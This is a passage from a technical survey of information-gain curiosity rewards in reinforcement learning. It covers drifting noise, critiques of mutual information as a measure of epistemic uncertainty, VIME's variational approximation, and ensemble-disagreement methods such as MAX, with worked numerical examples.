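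The number of parameters depends on the model as well as on the source. An agent could treat each possible picture on the 100-pixel screen as a separate outcome with its own unknown probability. There are 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, so the agent would practically never see the same one twice. With a uniform prior over all ways of dividing probability among them, each frame would yield about 0.61 bits, with no noticeable decline in any agent's lifetime. The formula for the total applies only once n is much larger than k.

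Bialek and colleagues find that the total grows as a power of n instead of logarithmically for models without a fixed number of parameters, such as those that learn an arbitrary smooth function. *Information theory and learning* suggests that this case may be crucial in practice, because real learning tasks can have too many effective parameters for the logarithmic formula ever to apply. A large neural network used as a world model is a plausible example.

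### Noise whose statistics drift

If the statistics of the noise keep changing, there is always something new to learn about them, as with a television that shows changing programmes or a sensor that slowly loses calibration. The proof by Caron and colleagues does not cover such cases because it assumes one fixed true parameter.

Suppose the same sensor has a noise variance of 1, which the agent now knows, but its true mean moves at random before each reading. The drift has a variance of 0.01 per step, so a typical step is a tenth the size of the noise. Even if the agent knows about the drift and tracks the mean as well as possible, it never learns the mean exactly. Its uncertainty levels off when each reading removes as much as the next step of drift adds, and every reading from then on yields about 0.05 nats. A sensor without drift yields that much at about the tenth reading and less from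 then on. Over 10,000 readings, the drifting sensor yields about 500 nats and the steady one about 5.

As with the coin that someone keeps replacing, the designer can treat the moving mean as part of the current situation. The information gain about the lasting parameters (the noise variance and the speed of the drift) then falls to zero. If the designer instead includes the moving mean in θ, the reward never stops.

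An agent that wrongly assumes a fixed mean averages all its readings, so its estimate lags further behind the truth while its confidence grows. The realised gain levels off at about 0.0017 nats per reading in this example, because the growing errors offset the growing confidence. The expected gain falls to zero as 1/(2n), just as it would if the mean were fixed. An agent rewarded for expected gain would therefore lose interest in a sensor whose mean it estimates badly, and would keep ignoring it even if the drift mattered for its task.

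### Errors in the posterior

All of these calculations used exact Bayesian updates, which are intractable for neural networks. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls mutual information "a fundamentally Bayesian object" because it requires the parameters to be random. Variational posteriors and ensembles approximate the exact distribution over parameters, but each can misstate the information gain even for simple, steady noise that the model represents accurately.

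Forgetting is one error that lets noise keep earning reward. Suppose an agent gradually discounts old flips of a fair coin, so that its belief never becomes narrower than about Beta(100, 100). Each flip then yields about 0.0036 bits forever. With the same curiosity weight and discount factor as before, this is worth 0.0036 in total, too little to compete with a goal worth 0.07. But a screen of 100 independent pixels that each behave like this coin would be worth 0.36, about five times as much as the goal, because small errors per parameter add up across the pixels, just as surprisal does.

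Correct updating is also what guarantees that the expected gain is never negative. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) proves the guarantee under consistent Bayesian updating, and warns that language-model agents don't update this way, so misleading documents can leave them more uncertain than before. (The lever showed that a single observation can do this to a perfect Bayesian too, though not on average.)

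### Whether mutual information measures ignorance

Even if all four premises hold, mutual information may not be the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but argue that the quantity does not behave as a measure of ignorance should. In their example of the coin of unknown bias, a uniform belief about θ, which usually represents complete ignorance, gives only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric uncertainty. An agent that is sure the coin always lands the same way up, but doesn't know which way, clearly knows more about the coin, yet its epistemic uncertainty is a full bit, the maximum. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

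They put the objection in terms of axioms. Three of these matter most here:

- Epistemic uncertainty should be greatest for a uniform belief.
- It should rise when a belief spreads out around the same mean.
- It should stay the same when a belief moves to a different mean without changing shape.

The first two axioms can't both hold if the second requires a strict increase whenever the belief spreads out. Replacing each value of θ in the uniform belief by 1 with probability θ, and by 0 otherwise, keeps the mean the same and spreads the belief out as far as possible. The result is the belief that the coin always lands the same way up. A measure that strictly obeys the second axiom must rank this belief above the uniform one, as mutual information does, and so violates the first.

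Wimmer and colleagues also state that mutual information violates the axiom about spreading, but this appears to be a mistake. Spreading a belief around the same mean leaves the predictive entropy unchanged and can't raise the average entropy remaining once θ is known, so mutual information, which is the difference between the two, can't fall. Their example instead changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) finds that a close approximation to mutual information satisfies this axiom and violates the other two.

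The third axiom does fail. One flip yields 0.039 bits if the agent's belief is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.043 bits if it is uniform between 0.45 and 0.85. (Wimmer and colleagues give 0.04 and 0.08, but the second figure seems too high.) This difference is appropriate for an agent meant to learn. It is much easier to tell a probability of 0.01 from 0.02 by observing outcomes than to tell 0.50 from 0.51, so a flip yields more information when the same spread of belief is closer to 0 or 1.

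How much the criticism matters depends heavily on what the measure is for. In a footnote, Wimmer and colleagues note that Houlsby and colleagues used mutual information to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, while they themselves are concerned with uncertainty about the outcome. A curiosity reward uses it as Houlsby and colleagues did. If an agent knows that a coin always lands the same way up, and thinks heads and tails equally likely, it learns everything about the coin from one flip, so a full bit is the right reward. An agent with a uniform belief about the coin's bias learns much less from one flip.

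A subtler problem is that the expected gain from one flip is a poor guide to how much there is to learn in the long run. After one flip, the agent has nothing more to learn about the coin that always lands the same way up, but it can keep learning about the coin of unknown bias. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe the expected gain as an estimate, possibly a very inaccurate one, of how far the predictive entropy would fall with unlimited data. If the agent starts with a uniform belief about the coin's bias, its estimate is 0.279 bits. The true figure is zero if the coin is fair, because the flips will always be unpredictable, and one bit if it has two heads. The estimate is right on average over the agent's prior, but wrong for both of these coins. They suggest reading the expected gain as a short-run reduction in uncertainty about the parameters, which is what a curiosity reward needs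 it to be.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to the other half of the decomposition, the average entropy that expected information gain subtracts. The agent can only estimate how much of the randomness is irreducible, and its estimate depends on what it has yet to learn. In their experiments with image classifiers, the estimate of this irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty fell as the training set grew in three of four cases, although it was expected to rise towards the true, constant level.

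Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the link between mutual information and the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. Suppose an agent can take readings at two locations. Every reading at the first is a fair coin flip, while a reading at the second reveals a hidden bit. However much data the agent collects at the first location, its uncertainty about a reading at the second stays at one bit, all of it epistemic by the mutual-information measure. A single reading at the second location removes that uncertainty. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which data the learner can get.

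This is a serious problem for a system that can only collect more of the same data, but an agent that chooses where to go can benefit from it. Expected information gain is zero at the first place and one bit at the second, so it correctly sends the agent to the second. The reward misleads the agent only if it can't reach the second place, for instance because a door is locked, since its model will keep predicting a gain of one bit that the agent can never collect.

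Another of Young's examples shows that whether something counts as pure noise depends on what else the agent has observed. A random bit is independent of the hidden bit, so the agent learns nothing about the hidden bit by looking at it. But if a sensor then reports whether the two bits are equal, looking at the random bit reveals the hidden one and is worth a full bit.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reject the search for axioms. They argue that a measure of uncertainty follows from the choice of loss function, the rule for scoring predictions. Logarithmic loss (surprisal) leads to mutual information, and squared error leads to the variance of the predictions across parameter settings. Their decomposition also has a third term, which measures how far the model's average prediction is from the truth. The agent can't compute this term from its own beliefs,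 and expected information gain leaves it out, so a wrong model can go unnoticed.

*On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) offers another alternative, but *probly* (2026) still describes the entropy decomposition as standard practice while acknowledging the criticism. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) cites the challenge from Wimmer and colleagues, and Alamri and colleagues show that its proposed measures are those that follow from squared error. Its epistemic measure for the coin is the variance of θ, which is 0.083 for the uniform belief and 0.25 for the belief that the coin always lands the same way up. Wimmer and colleagues objected to this same ranking in mutual information.

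## Variational inference over network weights

VIME (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration) brought the information-gain reward to continuous control, where states and actions are real numbers, as in moving the joints of a simulated robot. It did this by approximating the posterior over a neural network's weights. Earlier information-gain agents, such as the one Storck and colleagues built, counted transitions in a table. Houthooft and colleagues point out that for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker with 26 state and action dimensions, even ten bins per dimension would give a table of 10²⁶ entries.

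### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

To apply Bayes' rule after a transition, the agent needs its overall prediction for the next state, which for continuous weights is an integral:

p(s′) = ∫ p(s′ | θ) p(θ) dθ

This integral is a sum over two types of coin in the bag example, but for a neural network it runs over every possible combination of weights. VIME's world model for MountainCar, one of its simplest tasks, takes four inputs (three for the state and one for the action), passes them through 32 hidden units and predicts the three numbers of the next state. It has 259 weights, counting the constant terms, so trying ten values of each would mean evaluating 10²⁵⁹ networks. The model for Walker2D has 7,188 weights. The integral also has no convenient formula, because the prediction depends nonlinearly on the weights.

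### A bell curve for every weight

VIME replaces the true posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ; φ), in which each weight has its own Gaussian, independent of all the others:

q(θ; φ) = N(θ₁ | μ₁, σ₁²) × N(θ₂ | μ₂, σ₂²) × …

The symbol φ stands for all the means and standard deviations, so the MountainCar model needs 518 numbers instead of 259. Researchers call this a fully factorised or mean-field posterior. This approach predates 2016. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) traces variational inference in neural networks back to 1987 and credits Alex Graves with a practical method for independent Gaussian weights in 2011.

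Variational inference means choosing φ so that q lies as close as possible to the true posterior. The agent can't measure that distance directly, but it can use the identity

log p(D) = L(φ) + KL(q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ | D))

L(φ) = E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL(q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ))

The left-hand side of the first line doesn't depend on φ, so changing φ to raise L lowers the divergence from the true posterior by the same amount. Since the divergence is never negative, L never exceeds log p(D), which is why it is called the variational lower bound. The first term of L favours weights that fit the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior. VIME estimates the first term by averaging over ten sets of weights drawn from q, and the second has an exact formula.

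The agent's total reward is then the task reward plus

β KL(q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ))

where φ describes the belief before the transition and φ′ the belief after it. (The paper writes η for β.) This is the realised information gain, with q standing in for the posterior on both sides.

### The training loop

VIME repeats four steps until training ends:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and collects a batch of transitions, 5,000 in most tasks. It also stores them in a replay pool that holds the latest 100,000.
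2. For each transition in the batch, VIME calculates how far the belief would move if the agent updated on that transition alone, and adds the result to the reward.
3. The world model trains on the pool, with 500 updates on random batches of ten transitions.
4. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy using the combined rewards.

VIME draws its training batches at random from a pool of past transitions, because successive transitions from one run are very similar and this destabilises training. According to Houthooft and colleagues, random sampling also limits the build-up of approximation errors, which would compound if each approximate posterior became the prior for the next.

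The update in step 2 is hypothetical. VIME uses φ′ to compute the reward and then discards it, so it scores all 5,000 transitions against the same belief and can process them in parallel. Scoring against a fixed belief also over-rewards repeated observations within a batch, which the paper doesn't discuss. Suppose an agent flipped the coin from the bag 5,000 times within one batch. It would score every flip as a first flip, at an average of 0.31 bits, and receive more than 1,500 bits of reward for learning at most one bit about the coin. VIME updates the world model before the next batch, so the excess reward lasts for only one batch, but it favours trajectories that dwell on one novelty over trajectories that visit several.

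The pool also has a drawback, because it holds only the last 20 batches of 5,000 transitions and the model trains on nothing older. A place the agent left long ago can therefore become informative again. As with the agent that discounted its old coin flips, there is also a limit to how far the model's uncertainty about anything can fall.

### One step in place of an update

To find φ′, VIME would have to minimise

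ℓ(φ′) = KL(q(θ; φ′) ‖ q(θ; φ)) − E_q[log p(s′ | θ)]

in which the old belief plays the part of the prior and the average in the second term is over q(θ; φ′). A full minimisation for every transition would be slow, so VIME takes a single second-order step, one that divides the slope of ℓ by its curvature.

This takes little computation for two reasons. At the starting point φ′ = φ, the KL term has zero slope, so the whole slope comes from the log-probability of the new observation and can be computed by ordinary backpropagation. For the curvature, Houthooft and colleagues treat the log-probability as locally linear and keep only the curvature of the KL term. Because the weights are independent under q, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is diagonal, with entries 1/σ² for each mean and 2/σ² for each standard deviation, so VIME never has to store or invert a large matrix. The paper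 parametrises σ as log(1 + e^ρ) to keep it positive, which changes the entries but not the result.

The KL divergence is itself almost quadratic for small steps, so the reward has a closed form:

KL ≈ ½ λ² gᵀH⁻¹g = ½ λ² Σ σᵢ² (aᵢ² + ½ bᵢ²)

g is the vector of slopes and H is the Hessian. For weight i, aᵢ is the slope with respect to its mean and bᵢ is the slope with respect to its standard deviation. A full step would use a step size λ of 1, but the experiments used 0.01.

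A model with a single weight shows what this amounts to. Suppose the model predicts the next state as θ times an input of 1, with a noise variance of 1. The agent's belief about θ has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, so it predicts 0.5, and then it observes 1.5. An exact update moves the mean to 0.538 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.196. In nats, the realised gain is

½ [0.0385/0.04 − 1 − ln(0.0385/0.04) + 0.0385²/0.04] = 0.0189

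For the shortcut, the slope with respect to the mean equals the prediction error, 1, and the slope with respect to the standard deviation is −0.2. With λ = 1, the formula gives ½ × 0.04 × (1 + 0.02) = 0.0204, about 8% too high. The table repeats the calculation for a larger prediction error and for a much vaguer belief.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Prediction error | Exact gain (nats) | One-step approximation (nats) |
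|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.167 | 0.180 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.485 | 6.000 |

The approximation is good when the agent is already fairly sure of the weight. In the last row, where the agent is less sure, it overstates the gain about twelvefold. This may do little harm early in training, since it exaggerates the reward for unfamiliar transitions, which the agent should visit anyway. But the results are not reliable measurements of information in nats.

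The first two rows also show how VIME's reward relates to prediction error. When the belief about the weights is narrow, the reward is close to half the product of two factors. The first is the squared prediction error divided by the noise variance. The second is the variance in the prediction due to uncertainty about the weights, also divided by the noise variance. A prediction-error reward has only the first factor. For pure noise that the model describes correctly, the first factor keeps averaging about 1, but VIME's reward fades because the second factor shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of the weights.

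### Noise in the output and in the reward

Both factors depend on the noise variance the world model assumes, and Houthooft and colleagues don't say how they set it. Their appendix describes a Gaussian with a learned standard deviation, but that is the policy's distribution over actions. The omission matters for the television problem because, with a single fixed variance, VIME could make the same error as the agent with the misjudged sensor.

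Even with the right variance, one observed transition gives a poor estimate of the expected gain. The squared error of a Gaussian reading has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean, so the reward for the same action in the same state can easily differ several-fold between tries. The policy update averages over thousands of transitions, which removes much of this scatter but requires more data.

VIME is also limited to reactive exploration because its reward is available only after the transition. The paper lists planning with the world model as future work. Caron and colleagues likewise describe VIME as a one-step bonus inside a learner that doesn't plan.

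### What independent weights cost

Treating the weights as independent can hide what the agent doesn't know. For example, a model might have two weights whose sum determines the outcome in every place the agent has visited. Both weights start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise variance is 1. After 100 observations, the agent knows the sum precisely but has learned nothing about the difference, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change any prediction for those places.

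In the exact posterior, this appears as a strong negative correlation between the two weights. A factorised Gaussian cannot represent correlation, and the one closest to the posterior, in the direction of KL that VIME minimises, gives each weight a variance of 0.0099, compared with a true variance of 0.50.

Suppose the agent now considers an action whose outcome depends on the difference. The exact expected information gain is 0.549 nats, as large as it was before any data came in. Under the factorised posterior it is 0.0098 nats, 56 times too small. For another observation of the sum, the factorised posterior also gives 0.0098 nats, about twice the correct value. The agent would therefore be indifferent between observing the sum again, after 100 such observations, and observing the difference, about which it has learned nothing.

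Real networks have many such combinations of weights, and recording all their correlations takes a lot of memory. For one layer connecting 64 units to 64 others, a full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2017) uses a compromise called a matrix-variate Gaussian, which builds a layer's covariance from two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for its outputs. For the same layer, these two matrices have 4,160 distinct entries in total. The method treats weights in different layers as independent.

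Zhang and colleagues fit this posterior by adding correlated noise to the weights while training with K-FAC, an existing optimiser that already maintains estimates of both matrices. On standard regression benchmarks, their method's predictive variances were closer than those of earlier approximations to the variances from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method. They also reported more efficient exploration when they used the method for intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning. This is the most direct evidence that VIME's independence assumption hurts performance in practice as well as in constructed examples.

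### Dividing by the median

Information gains can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks and between stages of training, which would make β hard to choose. VIME therefore divides each gain by the median gain per trajectory, averaged over a fixed number of past trajectories. The step size λ multiplies every gain by λ², which cancels in this division, so λ does not affect the final reward.

The division preserves the ranking of transitions within a batch, but a reward measured relative to the recent median doesn't fade when all the gains fall together. Information gain was attractive as a remedy for noise because it does fade. Compare a screen of 100 independent pixels with a simple source that has one unknown parameter. After 1,000 observations of each, the next one yields about 0.05 nats for the screen and 0.0005 for the simple source. After 100,000 of each, it yields 0.0005 and 0.000005.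 If a typical step yields about as much as the simple source, dividing by that amount gives the screen a reward of 100 at both times.

As the agent learns, the spread of the gains shrinks in proportion to their size, so the gains keep their spread when divided by the median. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division is harmless because the variance of the gains converges to zero once the agent has fully learned the model, but that applies to the gains before division. If an agent watches a Gaussian source whose mean it has nearly learned, and the median comes from that same source, the divided reward averages about 2.2, with a standard deviation of 3.1, after either a thousand or a million readings.

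This is a less serious problem for exploration than for balancing curiosity against a task. An agent that stares at the screen reduces the gain available there but not elsewhere, so other places become relatively more attractive. But curiosity is no longer guaranteed to stop interfering with the task eventually, because that result requires the curiosity reward itself to converge to zero. In the general scheme that Caron and colleagues describe, the coefficient on the intrinsic reward may decrease over training. That would make curiosity's influence fade again, but on a schedule the designer has to choose, whether or not the agent has finished learning.

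### The experiments of 2016

Houthooft and colleagues first tested VIME on three simulated tasks with their usual frequent rewards removed:

- In MountainCar, the agent receives +1 for driving a car out of a valley on the right-hand side.
- In CartPoleSwingup, it receives +1 when a pole hinged to a moving cart points to within about 37 degrees of upright.
- In HalfCheetah, it receives +1 when a running robot has moved forward more than five units.

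The policies were trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. One comparison agent had no curiosity reward and explored only through Gaussian noise in its actions. A second comparison agent's curiosity reward was the squared prediction error of the same kind of Bayesian network. The paper plots the median and interquartile range over ten random seeds.

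The agent with action noise almost never reached a goal in any of the three tasks, and the one with the prediction-error reward also did poorly. VIME reached the goal in most cases. In MountainCar, the agent with action noise visited only states close to the starting region, while VIME explored much more widely.

The comparison with prediction error is the most informative one here, since both agents used a Bayesian network and only the reward differed. The paper reports no test with a random distractor, so something other than noise must have made the prediction-error agent fail, and Houthooft and colleagues don't identify it. Their evidence supports VIME as a way to find rare rewards but doesn't show whether it ignores random distractors, such as a noisy television.

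The hardest task was SwimmerGather, in which a two-link swimming robot must collect apples and avoid bombs, using a laser scanner to detect them. The robot must learn to swim before it can reach anything. No algorithm in an earlier benchmark had made progress on the task with simple exploration. With batches of 50,000 transitions and a pool of a million, VIME learned coordinated swimming movements without any reward for swimming. The paper calls these results promising but does not claim to have solved the task.

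Other experiments kept the usual rewards and added VIME to TRPO and two other algorithms, REINFORCE and ERWR. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, and ERWR fits the policy to past actions weighted by the rewards that followed. Both tend to settle too early on a mediocre policy. VIME improved performance in most cases, and helped REINFORCE and ERWR escape poor solutions in MountainCar and in DoublePendulum, a balancing task. It made no real difference in CartPole, where following the reward already leads to the best policy. Adding random noise to the rewards didn't help, so VIME's benefit did not come merely from disturbing the learner.

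In MountainCar, as expected, VIME performed like the agent with action noise alone when the coefficient β was too low, and explored at the expense of the task when β was too high. A wide range of values in between worked for all three algorithms. Dividing by the median probably helps, since it keeps the curiosity reward on a similar scale throughout training.

In a small demonstration in the appendix, a Bayesian network trained on a simple curve received data from outside its training range just before iteration 10,000. The KL divergence rose sharply, then fell again as the network learned to fit the new points, a decline that the division hides.

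### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's 2007 paper proposed rewarding an agent for improvements in how well it can compress its history. VIME's reward is closely related, because the negative of the variational lower bound can be read as a description length, the amount of code needed to store the history using the model. Let D be the history including the latest transition. The saving from replacing the old belief φ with the new belief φ′ is

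L(φ′) − L(φ) = KL(q(θ; φ) ‖ p(θ | D)) − KL(q(θ; φ′) ‖ p(θ | D))

If the new belief equals the true posterior, the last term is zero. If the old belief also matched the true posterior for the earlier history, the saving is the KL divergence of the old posterior from the new one, which is the realised information gain with its arguments reversed. For the single weight with a prediction error of 1, the reversed divergence is 0.0196 nats, compared with 0.0189 in the usual direction, so the direction makes little difference in this example.

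### A world model inside the value function

*Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (Barron, Ben Amor and Obst, 2018) applies VIME's calculation to learned features of the state. Many reinforcement-learning agents train a second network to estimate the value function. Its last hidden layer turns each state into a list of features (32 in the paper's experiments), from which a final linear layer computes the value. The paper's method, IMLE, trains a linear Bayesian model to predict the next state's features from the current features and the action. The reward is again the KL divergence between successive factorised Gaussians over the model's weights, divided by a running median.

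The method samples only the small linear model, which reduces computation. For Walker2D, Barron and colleagues count 14,080 multiplications to evaluate the model with ten samples, compared with 26,240 for VIME. The advantage grows with the size of the observation, and they suggest that the method could extend to camera images, but they didn't test this.

Their experiments also re-evaluate VIME on a small scale, using three random seeds and a newer algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On a sparse-reward version of Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-link arm, VIME and IMLE succeeded consistently and PPO alone did not. IMLE succeeded sooner than VIME. On sparse MountainCar all three methods succeeded, IMLE fastest. PPO's success there without curiosity suggests that the failures in the original MountainCar test depended partly on the learning algorithm or the details of the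 task. With ordinary frequent rewards, both curiosity methods beat PPO on Walker2D but did slightly worse than PPO on Ant, a four-legged robot. Three seeds are too few to show whether the small differences between IMLE and VIME are real.

The parameters now describe how value-related features evolve, so the agent has no incentive to learn about parts of the environment that the value function ignores. The agent might therefore ignore a television that has no bearing on reward. But the value function is trained on rewards that include curiosity, so the network could learn to represent a television that produces curiosity reward. The features also shift as the value function learns, and the world model has to adapt to them. Barron and colleagues found this harmless, since updates to the value function often reduced the world model's error, especially early in training.

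They also compare the information gained about the world model's weights with the information gained about the value estimate. In sampled examples, the first was never smaller than the second, but they could not prove this in general. The general claim follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result by which applying the same function to two distributions can't increase the KL divergence between them. The predicted value is a function of the model's weights, so a change in belief about the weights is always at least as large as the resulting change in belief about the value.

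### Exact posteriors over fewer weights

OpenAI has archived VIME's code and expects no further updates. Among newer work, Radji and Maillard (2026), in *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid variational inference by making the model simple enough for an exact posterior. They pass each input through a large set of cosine waves with random frequencies, which stay fixed, and model the unknown function as a weighted sum of the results. Only the weights in this sum are uncertain. With Gaussian noise, their posterior is exactly Gaussian, correlations included, and the expected information gain from a new input has a closed form:

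½ ln(1 + uᵀ(UᵀU + cI)⁻¹u)

Here u is the vector of random features for the new input, U is the matrix of feature vectors for all earlier inputs, I is the identity matrix and c is the noise variance. The method approximates a Gaussian process, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of features rather than the cube of the number of data points. Radji and Maillard report that it performs competitively with established deep exploration methods on control and navigation tasks.

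The formula avoids several of VIME's shortcuts. It does not depend on the outcome, so the agent can evaluate it before acting, and a surprising observation can't inflate the reward. For an input whose feature vector has length 1, with c = 1, the reward is 0.347 nats on the first visit and 0.005 nats after 99 visits.

In exchange, the method assumes the same noise everywhere and doesn't learn its features from the outcomes. It can't distinguish an unfamiliar region that follows a rule the agent already knows from one that doesn't, so the reward works much like one based on counting visits to similar inputs. If the input includes the picture on a television, the method treats each sufficiently different picture as a new place to explore.

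## Ensemble disagreement as an estimate of information gain

Another way to represent uncertainty about a world model is to train several models separately and see where their predictions differ. VIME needed a distribution over every weight, and the random-features method avoided that only by fixing its features in advance. An ensemble uses ordinary neural networks and training, and replaces the posterior with a few trained models.

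### Replacing the posterior with M models

Suppose the agent has trained M world models, called members. Shyam and colleagues assume that all members fit the data equally well, so each gets a probability of 1/M and every other parameter setting gets zero. Let pᵢ(s′) be member i's prediction for the next state after action a in state s. The agent's overall prediction p̄ is then the plain average

p̄(s′) = (1/M) Σᵢ pᵢ(s′)

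and the predictive form of expected information gain becomes

u(s, a) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

= (1/M) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Both lines come from the earlier derivation of the predictive form, with an average over ensemble members replacing the average over the posterior. Both equal the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the M predictions. Shyam and colleagues' agent, MAX (Model-Based Active eXploration), maximises this divergence as its reward in environments with discrete states.

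The reward u is the number of bits the next state would be expected to reveal about which ensemble member describes the true environment, if that member had been picked at random. Identifying one of M members takes log₂ M bits, so the reward can't exceed 2.3 bits for five members or 5 bits for 32. The first frame from a screen of 100 pixels, each with its own unknown bias, has an exact expected information gain of about 28 bits, but the reward from 32 members is at most 5. Once the members' predictions no longer overlap, the reward stops rising, so the agent can't distinguish a fairly unfamiliar place from a completely unfamiliar one.

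This limit applies to a single step, not to the total. A Bayesian agent with M fixed hypotheses would expect to gain at most log₂ M bits from them in its lifetime. An ensemble agent retrains all its members on the new data instead of working out which one is right. This in effect replaces its hypotheses, and its reward fades only if training brings the members to the same predictions.

### Ten flips of a coin

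Suppose the agent has flipped a fair coin ten times and seen five heads. With a uniform prior, the exact posterior is Beta(6, 6), and the expected information gain of the next flip is 0.06 bits. Now suppose each of ten ensemble members estimates the coin's bias from its own sample of ten flips, drawn with replacement from the ten the agent saw. Some members estimate 0.3 or 0.4, others 0.6 or 0.7. Averaged over such samples, their disagreement is 0.07 bits, close to the exact value.

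| Belief about the coin | Entropy of the average prediction (bits) | Average entropy of each prediction (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior after ten flips | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Ten members, each with its own resample | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Ten members, all fitted to the same ten flips | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two overfitted members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

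The last row shows how ensemble disagreement can reward noise. Two large networks may fit accidental details of the data so closely that one predicts heads with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1. Their disagreement is 0.53 bits, even though there is almost nothing left to learn about the coin. The formula is correct, since an agent that really held these two hypotheses would learn a lot from the next flip, but the hypotheses are wrong. After 1,000 flips, the exact gain and the disagreement of the resampled members have both fallen below 0.001 bits, but the overfitted pair still produces a reward of 0.53 bits per flip for as long as it overfits.

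### Where the differences between members come from

Ensemble members that started from the same weights and trained on the same data in the same order would stay identical, and the reward would always be zero. To make them differ, designers give each network its own random initial weights or train each one on a random resample of the data (the bootstrap). *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) does both. The general description of MAX uses resampling, but Shyam and colleagues found that random initial weights were enough in their discrete experiments.

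The two techniques reflect different kinds of ignorance. Random initial weights make members disagree about places the agent has never visited, because the data don't force their predictions there to match. But if all the members train to convergence on the same ten flips, they all predict 0.5 and their disagreement disappears too early, as in the third row of the table. Resampling preserves some disagreement where data are scarce, but it fails when there are almost none. After a single flip, every resample contains that one flip, so members that only count outcomes agree perfectly, although the expected information gain under the exact posterior is still 0.2 bits.

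Neither technique samples from the true posterior. Shyam and colleagues argue that even a fairly small ensemble can approximate it, since trained models are much more probable than random ones. This is a reason to think the members are plausible, but not necessarily as varied as the posterior. Networks with the same architecture may extrapolate in the same wrong way. They then agree about a place the agent knows nothing about, and the agent has no reason to go there.

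### The order-2 form for continuous states

For continuous states, each of MAX's members predicts a Gaussian, with its own mean and variance for every dimension of the next state. The entropy of a single Gaussian has an exact formula, but the entropy of an average of several Gaussians doesn't. MAX therefore replaces Shannon's entropy with the Rényi entropy of order 2:

H₂(p) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx

Squaring the average of M predictions gives a sum over pairs of members, and for Gaussians the integral of each pair's product has a closed form. In one dimension, with means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², it is

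∫ pᵢ(x) pⱼ(x) dx = exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / 2(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)) / √(2π(σᵢ² + σⱼ²))

The reward is again the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, now with H₂ in both places. This is called the Jensen–Rényi divergence. For two members with the same variance σ² and means a distance d apart, it simplifies to

−ln[½ (1 + exp(−d²/4σ²))]

which is 0.12 nats when the means are one standard deviation apart, 0.38 nats when they are two apart, and approaches ln 2, or 0.69, as they separate completely. For small d it is close to d²/8σ², the same as the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

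The two forms are functionally equivalent only while the members predict similar variances, though Shyam and colleagues call them equivalent in general terms. Suppose two members predict the same mean, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. They disagree about how noisy the outcome is, so observing it would be informative, and their Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.43 nats. The order-2 form gives −0.09, even though the expected information gain it is meant to estimate is never negative.

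The difference can be negative because the entropy is not concave. An entropy is concave if the entropy of an average of distributions is never less than the average of their separate entropies, so the difference between the two can't go below zero. *Interpretations of Renyi Entropies And Divergences* states that Rényi entropy is concave for orders from 0 to 1 and loses concavity above 1. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) defines the Jensen–Rényi divergence as the same difference of entropies that MAX uses. It notes that this difference can't be rewritten in terms of Rényi divergence, although the Shannon version can be rewritten in terms of KL divergence. *Least kth-Order and Rényi Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses the same name for a different quantity, which is built from Rényi divergences and is never negative. A reader who looks up the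 name may therefore find a guarantee of non-negativity that does not apply to MAX.

In one dimension, members with equal means produce a negative value only if one standard deviation is at least about six times the other. In two or more dimensions, they do so whenever one member is wider than the other by the same factor in every dimension, however small the factor. With 18 dimensions, standard deviations of 1 and 10 give a reward of about −19 nats. An agent that maximised this form directly might avoid places where its members disagree about the noise, although it would learn something there.

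### A temperature that hides the noise

MAX does not use the predicted variances as they stand. It first moves each of them towards an upper bound σ_U², the largest variance the networks may predict:

σ̂ᵢ² = (1 − λ) σ_U² + λ σᵢ²

The temperature λ lies between 0 and 1. Shyam and colleagues set it to 0.1 in all their continuous environments because, in a nearly deterministic environment, the agent could waste effort on precisely matching the members' tiny predicted variances. They also warn that ignoring the variances in a noisy environment could lead to poor exploration.

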